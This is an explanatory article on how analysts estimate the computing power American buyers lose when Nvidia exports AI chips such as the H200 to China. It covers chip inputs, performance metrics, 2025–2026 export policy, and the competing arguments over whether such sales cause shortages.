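# The opportunity cost of exporting AI chips and how it is measured

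## How AI chips are made, compared and licensed for export

The opportunity cost of exporting AI chips is the computing power that domestic buyers go without when a chipmaker uses scarce parts or factory time to fill foreign orders. AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer, with over 90% of sales of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia designs the chips and other companies make the parts, so orders from Shanghai and Ohio can draw on the same suppliers.

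That overlap became a policy question in 2025 and 2026, while the US government was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China. Outsiders cannot see which American order, if any, a given export displaced, so analysts estimate the cost indirectly. They work out how many domestic chips the same inputs could have made and how much computing power those chips would have supplied.

### Opportunity cost in a small factory

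An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by putting a scarce input to one use instead of its best alternative. Suppose a factory has 120 electric motors and can get no more this year. It can build small pumps, which take 3 motors each and move 10 litres of water a second, or large pumps, which take 4 motors each and move 25 litres a second. A foreign customer orders 40 small pumps, which uses all the motors. The factory could have used the same motors to build 30 large pumps for customers at home.

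The exchange rate between the two products is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75 large pumps for each small one. The performance ratio is 2.5, because a large pump has 2.5 times the capacity of a small one. Multiplying the two gives 1.875, the capacity lost at home for each unit of capacity exported. Dividing the totals gives the same result, since customers at home forgo 750 litres a second and the customer abroad receives 400. For chips, the corresponding figure is the compute loss ratio.

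All of this depends on a fixed stock of motors. If the supplier can deliver another 120 motors in time, the factory fills both orders and customers at home lose nothing. They also lose nothing if they had no use for 30 more large pumps.

### The inputs of an AI chip

An AI chip has more than one scarce part. Its main inputs are logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

A logic wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a processor before cutting them into pieces called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the dies for the two Nvidia generations most relevant here, Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024). A Hopper chip has one logic die. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that by the time of Blackwell, dies were approaching the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once. Nvidia then began joining two dies into a single processor.

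High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data that the processor works on. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it by stacking 8 or 12 memory dies, and several of these stacks sit beside the processor. Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks with very dense wiring. TSMC's packaging technology is called CoWoS.

Every finished chip needs all of these inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits output. If a chip takes *d* logic dies, *m* memory stacks and *p* units of packaging capacity, then supplies of *D*, *M* and *P* allow at most

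N = min(D/d, M/m, P/p)

chips. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, takes 2 logic dies and 8 memory stacks. Imagine a month with 2,000 good dies, 6,400 stacks and enough packaging capacity for 900 chips. The dies would suffice for 1,000 chips and the stacks for 800, so Nvidia gets 800 chips and has 400 dies left over. Another thousand dies would add nothing to output, while eight more stacks would add a chip. In such a month an exported chip costs domestic buyers something only through the memory it contains.

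The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, applied this reasoning to exports in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The paper describes memory, wafer capacity and packaging as rivalrous, meaning that a weaker chip for China uses the same production resources as a B300. The argument applies only to the extent that TSMC or the memory makers cannot expand to meet the extra demand. Memory was in short supply by January 2026, according to McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that singles out high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among several shortages.

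### Speed, memory bandwidth and TPP

Converting lost chips into lost computing power requires a measure of speed, and a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. The format sets how many binary digits, or bits, each number takes up. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4 (FP stands for floating point). Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, eight have 256 and four have 16, so shorter formats round more coarsely, but chips run faster with them. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, though the B300 is about three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8.

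Hopper chips can calculate at precisions as low as FP8, and Blackwell chips can go as low as FP4. Nvidia's own version of FP4 limits rounding error by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor. Nvidia says its accuracy is close to that of FP8, often within about 1%. But developers were slow to adopt FP4. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) found no flagship model known to have been trained in FP4, so it compared chips mainly at FP8.

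Advertised speeds also need correcting, because many of Nvidia's headline figures assume structured sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, allowing the processor to skip some of the work. Nvidia's H200 datasheet (2023) lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for FP8, with a footnote that reads "with sparsity". The dense speed, with no work skipped, is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Comparing a sparse figure for one chip with a dense figure for another introduces an error of up to a factor of two. Even dense figures are theoretical peaks that real workloads may not reach.

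A chip's performance also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory stacks and the processor, measured in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. If data arrives too slowly, even a fast processor can sit idle. According to IFP, processor speed is usually the limit in training. Running a finished model, known as inference, has two stages. The processor first reads the user's input, and its speed is usually the limit. It then generates the output piece by piece, mostly waiting for data from memory. A chip with modest speed and high bandwidth can therefore be poor for training but good for inference.

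US export rules measure a chip's speed with a single number, total processing performance (TPP), which is its dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the format. The H200's TPP at FP8 is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The multiplication cancels the usual speed gain from shorter formats, so the B200, another Blackwell chip, has a TPP of 36,000 at FP16, FP8 and FP4. The B300's TPP is 36,000 at FP8 but 54,000 at FP4, and the rules use the highest figure. IFP objects that TPP treats FP4 and FP8 operations as comparable when for many workloads they are not. TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth.

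### Five chips compared

The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. The H200's speeds and bandwidth come from Nvidia's product page. The B200 and B300 speeds are one eighth of those Nvidia lists for its eight-chip HGX servers.

| Chip | Logic dies | Memory stacks | Memory dies per stack | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | – | – | 148 | 296 | none | – | 2,368 |
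| H200 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 4.8 | 15,832 |
| B30A (reported) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 6,750 | about 4 | 27,000 |
| B200 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 7.75–8 | 54,000 |

Two rows are less well sourced than the rest. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Its FP8 speed comes from IFP, its FP16 speed is half of that by the usual rule, and dashes mark specifications without a manufacturer's source. The B30A was a proposed Blackwell chip for China. Its row is based on press reports, relayed by IFP, that it would have one logic die, four memory stacks and half the performance of a B300. The entries for speed, bandwidth and stack height are the B300's figures, either halved or copied. Nvidia says all Blackwell products have two dies, so a one-die design would have been a departure.

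Stack heights are easy to get wrong. When Nvidia corrected its technical article on the B300 in September 2025, it added a note that the chip has "12 HBM stacks instead of 8", but the corrected text describes eight stacks, each 12 dies high. The memory capacities show that the text is right. Micron (2025) supplies 36-gigabyte stacks of 12 dies for the B300, and eight of them make the 288 gigabytes that Nvidia advertises. For the B200, Micron lists 24-gigabyte stacks of 8 dies, and eight of those make 192 gigabytes, which also matches Nvidia's figure. The H200 uses the same 24-gigabyte type, according to Micron (2024), and its six stacks total 144 gigabytes, just above the 141 that Nvidia quotes.

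A B300 contains 96 memory dies and an H200 contains 48, although the B300 has only a third more stacks, because its stacks are taller. Taller stacks add capacity without adding bandwidth, which is why the B200 and the B300 move data at about the same rate.

Some published speeds for Blackwell chips are higher than those in the table. Nvidia's technical article lists 5,000 at FP8 for both chips and 15,000 at FP4 for the B300, because it describes versions that draw more power than the ones in HGX servers. The two bandwidth figures for the B300 also come from Nvidia. The article lists 8 terabytes per second, while the datasheet for the DGX B300 server lists 62 for eight chips, or 7.75 each.

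The choice of measure matters much more than these discrepancies. A B300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H200 when both run at FP8, and 6.8 times as fast when the B300 runs at FP4 and the H200 at FP8. It has about 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth. The gap is wider for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which is now entering full production. Nvidia's preliminary figures for a Rubin chip are 17,500 teraflops at FP8 and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

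### Export policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too, but that summer it approved sales in limited quantities. Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the chip. In August President Trump said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, and press reports connected the idea with the B30A. The administration decided against that chip in November. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

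The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The H200 meets both limits, the B200 and B300 meet neither, and the B30A as reported would have exceeded the first. The rule also caps exports of each product at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters must certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according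 to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that limited deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, while Beijing held back large-scale imports and some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 16 November BIS had announced a further restriction, which bars data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese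 clients with significant computing power without a US licence. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

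## The case that exports cost American buyers computing power

Opponents of chip sales to China argue that during a shortage, exports delay chips for American buyers. If Nvidia puts a memory stack into an H200 for a Chinese company, it can't use that stack in a B200 for an American one, and an American buyer has to wait until suppliers can make more. The fullest version of the argument is in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026). IFP estimates that making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, and that the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gained.

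### The argument before it had numbers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and American Compass, a think tank, made the argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 September 2025. They wanted Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip sellers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. ARI (2025) wrote that the H20 and the planned Blackwell chips for China "draw on the same scarce inputs" as other AI chips, including memory stacks and packaging lines, so more shipments to China would make chips harder for American firms to get when demand peaked. The two groups also disputed the idea that such sales have "no domestic opportunity cost", but they did not estimate the cost.

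Nvidia had replied to the bill by denying that chips were scarce. ARI pointed out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had told investors in August that H100s and H200s were sold out. It added that if Nvidia was right about supply, the bill would cost the company nothing, because Nvidia could fill every American order and then sell to China. This is a good argument against a company that denies any shortage, but it leaves out the time and effort needed to prove that no American order is waiting. It also gives no estimate of the cost of a real shortage.

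Former national security officials, including Matt Pottinger and David Feith, backed the bill in a second letter that autumn. ARI's president, Brad Carson, summed up the proposal as "sell the chips to U.S. labs first" (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, argued that Chinese buyers should be "last in line" if AI chips stay scarce (Fedasiuk, 2025, *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*).

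Microsoft and Amazon, which buy chips in huge numbers, backed the bill, and Nvidia opposed it. As Fedasiuk explains, the bill would also have exempted cloud companies that met certain security standards from export licences for their own data centres abroad. That exemption would have been useful to them even with no chip shortage, so their support is not clear evidence that large American buyers were losing chips to China. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

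In IFP's October 2025 report on the B30A, how much computing power American buyers lose depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent (zero if supply is fully inelastic). IFP ran its export scenarios with both elastic and inelastic supply, assuming that American chip companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, 4.34 million of them from Nvidia. In the most conservative export scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, or about 1.13 million B300-equivalents. If supply is elastic, Nvidia makes those chips in addition to what it sells elsewhere, and the United States gets 4.0 times as much new computing power as China. If supply is inelastic, the chips come out of other customers' purchases, and the ratio falls to 3.3.

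IFP assumed that American buyers would take three quarters of the chips not sold to China and that allied countries would take the rest. With inelastic supply, Americans would therefore lose about 850,000 B300-equivalents and allies about 280,000. Their combined loss equals China's gain. Because the B30A would have had half the parts and half the speed of a B300, the exchange rate is 0.5, the performance ratio is 2 and the compute loss ratio is 1.

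That result changes when the exported chip is an older one. In its December 2025 report on Hopper chips, IFP noted that a wafer of Blackwell processors yields more computing power than a wafer of Hoppers, so shifting capacity from Blackwells to Hoppers shrinks the world's total supply of computing power. IFP did not say by how much. It thought Nvidia would hesitate to shift much capacity, since Blackwells probably earn more per wafer, but might still shift some to keep a foothold in China.

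### Selling from stock and making new chips

The BIS rule gives no method for checking an exporter's certificate that sales to China will not delay American orders. In its March 2026 report, IFP proposed one that separates two ways an export can divert supply. Nvidia can sell China finished chips that an American customer would have bought, or it can make chips for China with production capacity that would otherwise have made comparable or better chips for American customers.

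For finished chips, IFP asks whether at least one American customer would buy them at the price offered to China, and it found only weak public evidence that one would. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia reportedly held some 700,000 unsold H200s while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Chinese companies were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200, which was less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers in the United States were asking but well above the $17,000 to $19,000 available to some customers. Only Nvidia and its customers know who would have bought at $27,000, so IFP recommends that BIS ask them.

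An export counts as a diversion if even one American buyer wanted the chips at the Chinese price and could not get them. If the only such buyer wanted 500 H200s, the loss would be 500 chips, however many went to China. Sales from stock also take less computing power from American buyers than sales of newly made chips, because the memory in a finished H200 can no longer go into a B200. At worst, an American customer loses one H200 for each one exported, so the compute loss ratio for sales from stock cannot exceed 1.

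For new production, IFP sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. American and Chinese orders compete for at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
3. The inputs used for Chinese orders would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

If the first condition did not hold, the two sets of orders would not affect each other, and if the second did not hold, suppliers could fill both. The third is the hardest to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the export. TSMC could have given the freed capacity to a phone maker or a customer in Japan, for example. IFP considers it highly likely that all three conditions hold in 2026, citing suppliers' statements that their capacity is sold out and its own estimate that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

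Its most direct evidence for the third condition is an episode from March 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s since the start of the year and was waiting for Beijing to approve imports. It reportedly stopped production and moved the capacity at TSMC to Rubin chips. Rubin already had confirmed orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The switch is good evidence that H200s for China and Rubins for American buyers compete for TSMC's capacity. But the figure of 75,000 depends on memory, and the switch is weaker evidence that the two chips compete for memory, because they use different generations of it.

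IFP concludes that the 250,000 new H200s probably did take capacity from American customers. They would have displaced up to 187,500 B200s at IFP's conversion rate between the two chips. But that displacement happened when Nvidia made the H200s, and BIS cannot recover the memory in them by refusing to license their export. A refusal could only redirect the finished chips toward other buyers and discourage Nvidia from making more.

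The distinction between stock and new production matters because Nvidia had so many finished chips. IFP estimates that the BIS rule would cap exports at between 787,500 and about one million H200s. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made 250,000 more in early 2026, for a total of 950,000 if it sold none in the meantime. With that many, it could have come close to the cap, or reached it, without making any more. Weeks after the halt, however, Huang said that production for China was restarting. IFP infers that Nvidia either had fewer H200s than that total or meant to keep some in the United States.

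### From memory stacks to computing power

The calculation itself is short. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight of the same type. IFP calls this unit rivalry, meaning that two chips need the identical part, so each stack used in one is unavailable to the other. Nvidia decides how to divide its stacks between the two products and does not need a supplier to change anything. If memory is the scarce input and nobody can make more of it, then

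6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 B200s lost for each H200 made,

and 100,000 H200s, with their 600,000 stacks, displace 75,000 B200s.

The next step converts chips into computing power, using dense FP8 speeds in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). A B200 runs at about 4,500 and an H200 at 1,979, so each H200 costs

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 teraflops,

and the compute loss ratio is 3,375 ÷ 1,979, or about 1.7.

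The ratio is above 1 because the newer B200 delivers about 563 teraflops per memory stack, compared with about 330 for the H200. With an order of 100,000 H200s, China gains 198 million teraflops and B200 buyers forgo 338 million. The net loss of computing power is about 140 million teraflops, equivalent to 31,000 B200s.

IFP's calculation treats all 75,000 B200s as chips that American customers would have received, whereas the October report divided the loss between the United States and its allies.

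It repeated the calculation for chips from other American designers, again dividing six by the number of memory stacks in each. The ratio is nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and for Trainium3, which Amazon designed for its own cloud service, and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. An H200 order that displaced Maias would therefore deprive American buyers of about 50% more computing power than one that displaced B200s.

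These higher ratios are less certain than the 1.7. AMD and Amazon report speeds in the MXFP8 variant, so IFP offers the comparison only as an estimate. More importantly, IFP does not list any of the three chips among those that use the same memory part as the H200. They compete with the H200 through capacity rivalry, in which two chips need different parts made on largely the same equipment. An H200 order takes memory from a Maia only if a memory maker changes what it produces, and suppliers negotiate volumes six to twelve months ahead. IFP expects this diversion more from sustained H200 production than from a short run.

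### Which American customers would wait

Who loses depends on where Nvidia gets the capacity. IFP describes two scenarios.

In the first case, Nvidia makes H200s within the capacity it has already booked and cuts its own output of Blackwells and Rubins. It can do this fairly quickly because TSMC's customers reserve capacity years ahead but choose the products much later. For 2026, Nvidia has reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, and IFP thinks it had set little of that aside for H200s. Every major American cloud provider and leading AI developer uses Blackwells and Rubins, so all of them could face delays. xAI would be among the most exposed because it relies almost entirely on Nvidia, while Google and Amazon also have their own chips.

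Nvidia would also lose revenue in this scenario. IFP's October report estimated the average price of a Blackwell at about $45,800, so three quarters of a Blackwell brings in roughly $34,300, compared with $27,000 for the H200 that replaces it. Production costs would change the comparison, since 0.75 of a B200 contains more silicon than an H200. Still, when memory is the limit, a company that wanted only to maximise this year's revenue would have little reason to replace Blackwells with H200s. Nvidia's switch to Rubins in March is consistent with this. Its decision to resume H200 production soon afterwards suggests that it either valued the Chinese market for other reasons or did not expect to lose many Blackwell sales.

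In the second scenario, Nvidia obtains additional wafers, memory and packaging for the H200s without cutting production of its other products. If suppliers have spare capacity, no other company loses supply. Otherwise, the loss falls on other customers of TSMC and the memory makers. Some of these customers are intermediaries, such as Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips (TPUs) and books capacity for them. If Broadcom had to wait for that capacity, Google could receive its newest TPUs late, and so could the companies that use them through Google, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. AMD, Amazon and Microsoft could lose output in the same way.

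The compute loss ratio is much less certain here than in the first scenario. It could reach 2.6 if the displaced chips were Maias. But Apple is one of TSMC's largest customers, and IFP notes that if Apple lost capacity, buyers of iPhones and Macs would bear the loss. American buyers would then lose no AI computing power. The ratio depends on contracts and allocation decisions that TSMC and the memory makers do not publish.

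### A maximum, and a delay

IFP calls its figures "maximum potential trade-offs" because they assume that the supply of memory cannot grow. If memory makers instead produced extra stacks for half of an H200 order, the displacement rate, the share of the order's memory taken from other buyers, would be 50%. The order for 100,000 H200s would then displace 37,500 B200s, and the compute loss ratio would drop to 0.85. The United States loses more computing power than China gains only if the displacement rate is above about 59%. IFP believes that memory supply in 2026 is close enough to fixed for the rate to exceed that threshold.

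IFP writes that 100,000 H200s "could delay production" of 75,000 B200s, then says in the next sentence that each export "forfeits" 1.7 times its processing performance, but a delay and a forfeit are different losses. If memory supply catches up after a year, American buyers will have gone without 75,000 B200s for that year, while Chinese buyers will keep their H200s for the chips' whole working life. If that is four years, China would gain more than twice as much computing power as the United States lost. The ratio of 1.7 applies while the shortage lasts, which may still be the period that matters to a company trying to train a model before its rivals do. A longer shortage would also bring the lifetime comparison closer to that ratio.

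CNAS made the argument more bluntly in May 2026, writing that every chip exported to a competitor such as China is "one fewer" for American companies and their allies. This is simpler than IFP's claim that each H200 displaces three quarters of a more powerful chip. CNAS does not independently support that calculation, because it cites the March report for the point that older chips use the same limited capacity. But it explains more fully why chip production became the main limit on new computing power in 2026.

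CNAS also wants the United States to export chips aggressively to its allies. Those exports involve the same physical trade-off, because an H200 uses six memory stacks whether it goes to Shanghai or Tokyo. But CNAS says most exports outside China go to data centres that American companies build abroad, where those companies still decide how to use the computing power. If they could not build abroad, they might run out of sites with enough electricity before they ran out of chips. The case against sales to China therefore depends on who controls the exported chips as well as on how many domestic chips they displace.

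Sales so far have been much smaller than in these scenarios. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would amount to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. If Nvidia had made all of them with memory that could have gone into B200s, they would have displaced at most 67,000 B200s, or just under 2% of the 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025. If the chips came from Nvidia's existing stock, they displaced none. Nvidia has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its latest quarterly forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

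## The case that exports cost American buyers little or nothing

Defenders of chip sales to China make two arguments, often in the same article. The first is that exports take nothing from American buyers today, because chips are plentiful or export chips have their own supply chain. The second is that foreign sales help the American chip industry grow, so American buyers get more and better chips later. Evidence of a shortage counts against the claim that chips are plentiful, but someone who accepts that chips are scarce can still believe that revenue from China will help end the shortage.

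### Nvidia's denials in 2025

Huang told investors in August 2025 that everything was sold out. Nvidia posted a clarification on X on 2 September, which Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out* (2025). The company said that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had running, but that Nvidia still had "more than enough" of both chips to fill new orders without delay. It also said that selling the H20 "has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products", according to the text TipRanks carried. Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act addressed "a problem that does not exist", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*.

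The bill could have blocked Nvidia's H20 sales. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, had just told investors that those sales could reach $5 billion in one quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025).

In July, Nvidia had told its Chinese customers that it had a limited number of H20s and could not quickly make more because TSMC lacked the capacity, S&P Global reported. That is consistent with Nvidia's denial if the company meant to sell only H20s it had already built. But if TSMC had no capacity for more H20s, Nvidia could have made them only by waiting or by taking capacity from another chip. The denial is therefore plausible for finished H20s but is weak evidence about new production, including the H200s that Nvidia made for China in 2026.

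Nvidia also argued that there was no evidence of American buyers failing to get advanced chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware. The leading AI developers did not complain in public, and none published a formal position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which was campaigning for the bill, suggested in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that Nvidia could move a critic "to the back of the line". That risk would explain the developers' silence whether or not chips were short, so the silence is poor evidence for either side.

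### Cloud rentals and new chips

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made a similar claim that summer. In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on 30 July 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked him how the administration would balance chip deals with Gulf states against building at home when TSMC could make only so many chips. "Right now we're not seeing chip constraint", Kratsios answered, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said that the largest American cloud companies had the chips they needed and that supply would be sufficient for the next couple of years. He also promised that the administration would act if American companies ever lost their priority.

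Kratsios was well placed to know what the largest cloud companies thought, but chipmakers have good reason to serve their largest customers first, so a start-up might have given him a different answer. His forecast also went out of date quickly. Data-centre space was the main limit on AI computing in 2025, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, but by early 2026 the limit was chip production.

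Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, wrote that many companies were struggling to rent Nvidia chips from cloud providers, but that this was "separate from the issue" of whether Nvidia could supply new ones, according to a summary by Transformer. He also suggested that long waits for new chips might be normal for such complex products.

The distinction is sound. A cloud company can have a waiting list for its chips because it has run out of buildings or electricity, in which case extra chips would not shorten the list. This explanation fits SemiAnalysis' account of 2025. It fits 2026 less well, because a cloud company with space for more chips can meet rising demand by buying them, if someone will sell them. Instead, H100 rents rose by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Higher rents alone do not prove that chip factories were full, but they make Triolo's explanation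 harder to apply, together with the shift from scarce buildings to scarce chips.

Allen disagreed with the official he had interviewed. He told Transformer that since 2022 there had been more willing buyers than Nvidia chips, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. His claim doesn't hold for chips in stock that nobody else wanted, and it doesn't show how many of those customers were American.

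### Separate supply chains

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer and consultant, gave a different reason in 2026 for thinking that exports don't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. He argued in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, have "distinct supply chains". They use different generations of TSMC's manufacturing process and of high-bandwidth memory, and different versions of CoWoS packaging. Howell concluded that Nvidia has no practical way to shift production from one to the other and can make both as demand requires.

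This comparison leaves out Blackwell. IFP's compute loss ratio of 1.7 is for the B200, which uses the same type of memory stack as the H200. Rubin uses different parts, but these can still compete with the H200's for the same equipment, as Nvidia's reported switch from H200s to Rubins in March 2026 suggests. Howell himself wrote that Nvidia was "prioritizing capacity" for its newer chips, which would be unnecessary if the products shared no capacity.

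His argument about the volume of sales is stronger. American and Chinese restrictions had kept shipments small and irregular, and the 25% tariff gave Nvidia a reason to prefer American customers. These are good reasons to think that exports have cost American buyers little so far, but they would not hold if Beijing opened its market and Nvidia could pass the tariff on to Chinese buyers.

Howell also objects on principle to officials directing what a private company makes. He notes that American agencies used to regulate operations and prices in transport and telecommunications, and that the country began to abandon the practice in the 1970s because markets did better. His objection is to the remedy, so it would apply even if every exported H200 delayed a B200.

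### How Chinese revenue could increase American supply

Supporters of the growth argument rarely set out all of its steps. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, focuses on research, writing in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that the exports would "bankroll R&D into next-generation chips". Howell argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that less foreign revenue, capital and collaboration would slow American innovation over the long run. He also argued that export controls had already made chip designers spend effort on weaker products, which he called "innovation in reverse".

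Foreign orders could also increase factory capacity. TSMC and the memory makers add capacity when they expect enough orders to use it. If Nvidia can count on Chinese customers as well as American ones, it can promise to buy more, and the added capacity may later supply American buyers.

Larger volumes can reduce costs too. Nvidia has to design a chip only once, however many it sells. If the design costs *F* and each chip costs *c* to make, the average cost of *Q* chips is

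c + F/Q,

which falls as Q rises. American buyers benefit if Nvidia passes the saving on.

The last step of the argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei can then spend the money on developing better chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued early on that a shortage of American chips enlarges the market for Chinese ones and so attracts investment. Howell warned of "designing out", in which foreign companies replace American technology until their products contain none and American export rules no longer reach them.

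A second Brookings article, *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), applied the argument to a bill that would have let American companies buy chips Nvidia had agreed to sell to Chinese ones. It argued that Chinese buyers who knew this would offer less, and that rivals outside the United States could exploit the public notices of pending deals. It added that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft are donors, but both companies backed the bill, so their donations do not explain the article's opposition to it.

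ITIF, Howell and Brookings do not estimate how many extra chips American buyers would receive, or when. Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how large the effect could be.

### The argument tested against Nvidia's accounts

The table covers the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. All the figures except the Chinese sales come from Nvidia's report of 17 November.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
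| Total revenue | 115.8 |
| Licensed Hopper sales to China | 2.4 |
| Operating expenses, including research | 9.2 |
| Net income | 65.3 |
| Share repurchases and dividends | 28.1 |

The Hopper sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, whereas China used to account for a much larger share. Customers with Chinese billing addresses supplied 17% of revenue in one financial year and 13% in the next, according to Fortune (2025), which also cited an estimate of $12 billion for H20 shipments in 2024. Those percentages cover all of Nvidia's products, so they are not directly comparable with the 2%, but the difference in definition cannot explain so large a decline. The rest of the business has meanwhile become much larger. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter without selling any data-centre computing products to China. That quarter has an extra week, but the forecast still implies that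 revenue per week will grow by about 4%.

Nvidia could have spent another $2 billion on research without selling anything to China. In the quarter, it returned three times as much to shareholders as it spent on all its operating expenses. It also held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3*.

But some of Nvidia's researchers are short of chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, said in April 2026 that his team's main complaint was a lack of GPUs. He said that when he asks for more, Huang tells him "those are sold" (Goldman, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, 2026). More revenue from China would not have solved the shortage. Catanzaro added that scarcity had pushed his team to build more efficient models, so it had some benefit for research.

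The saving from larger volumes is also small at present. Nvidia's operating expenses came to $7.94 for every $100 of revenue with the Chinese sales, and the same expenses would have come to $8.11 without them. American buyers would get that 17-cent saving only if Nvidia cut its prices, and it has little reason to do so while it can sell everything it makes.

The supplier argument is harder to dismiss, because it depends on future orders rather than existing cash. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion while the company was forecasting no Chinese data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Demand elsewhere was evidently enough to justify that 40% increase. Chinese orders might have justified a larger one, but only if suppliers expected those orders to come, and Howell's own description of H200 production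 as "stop-and-start" suggests they had little reason to expect that.

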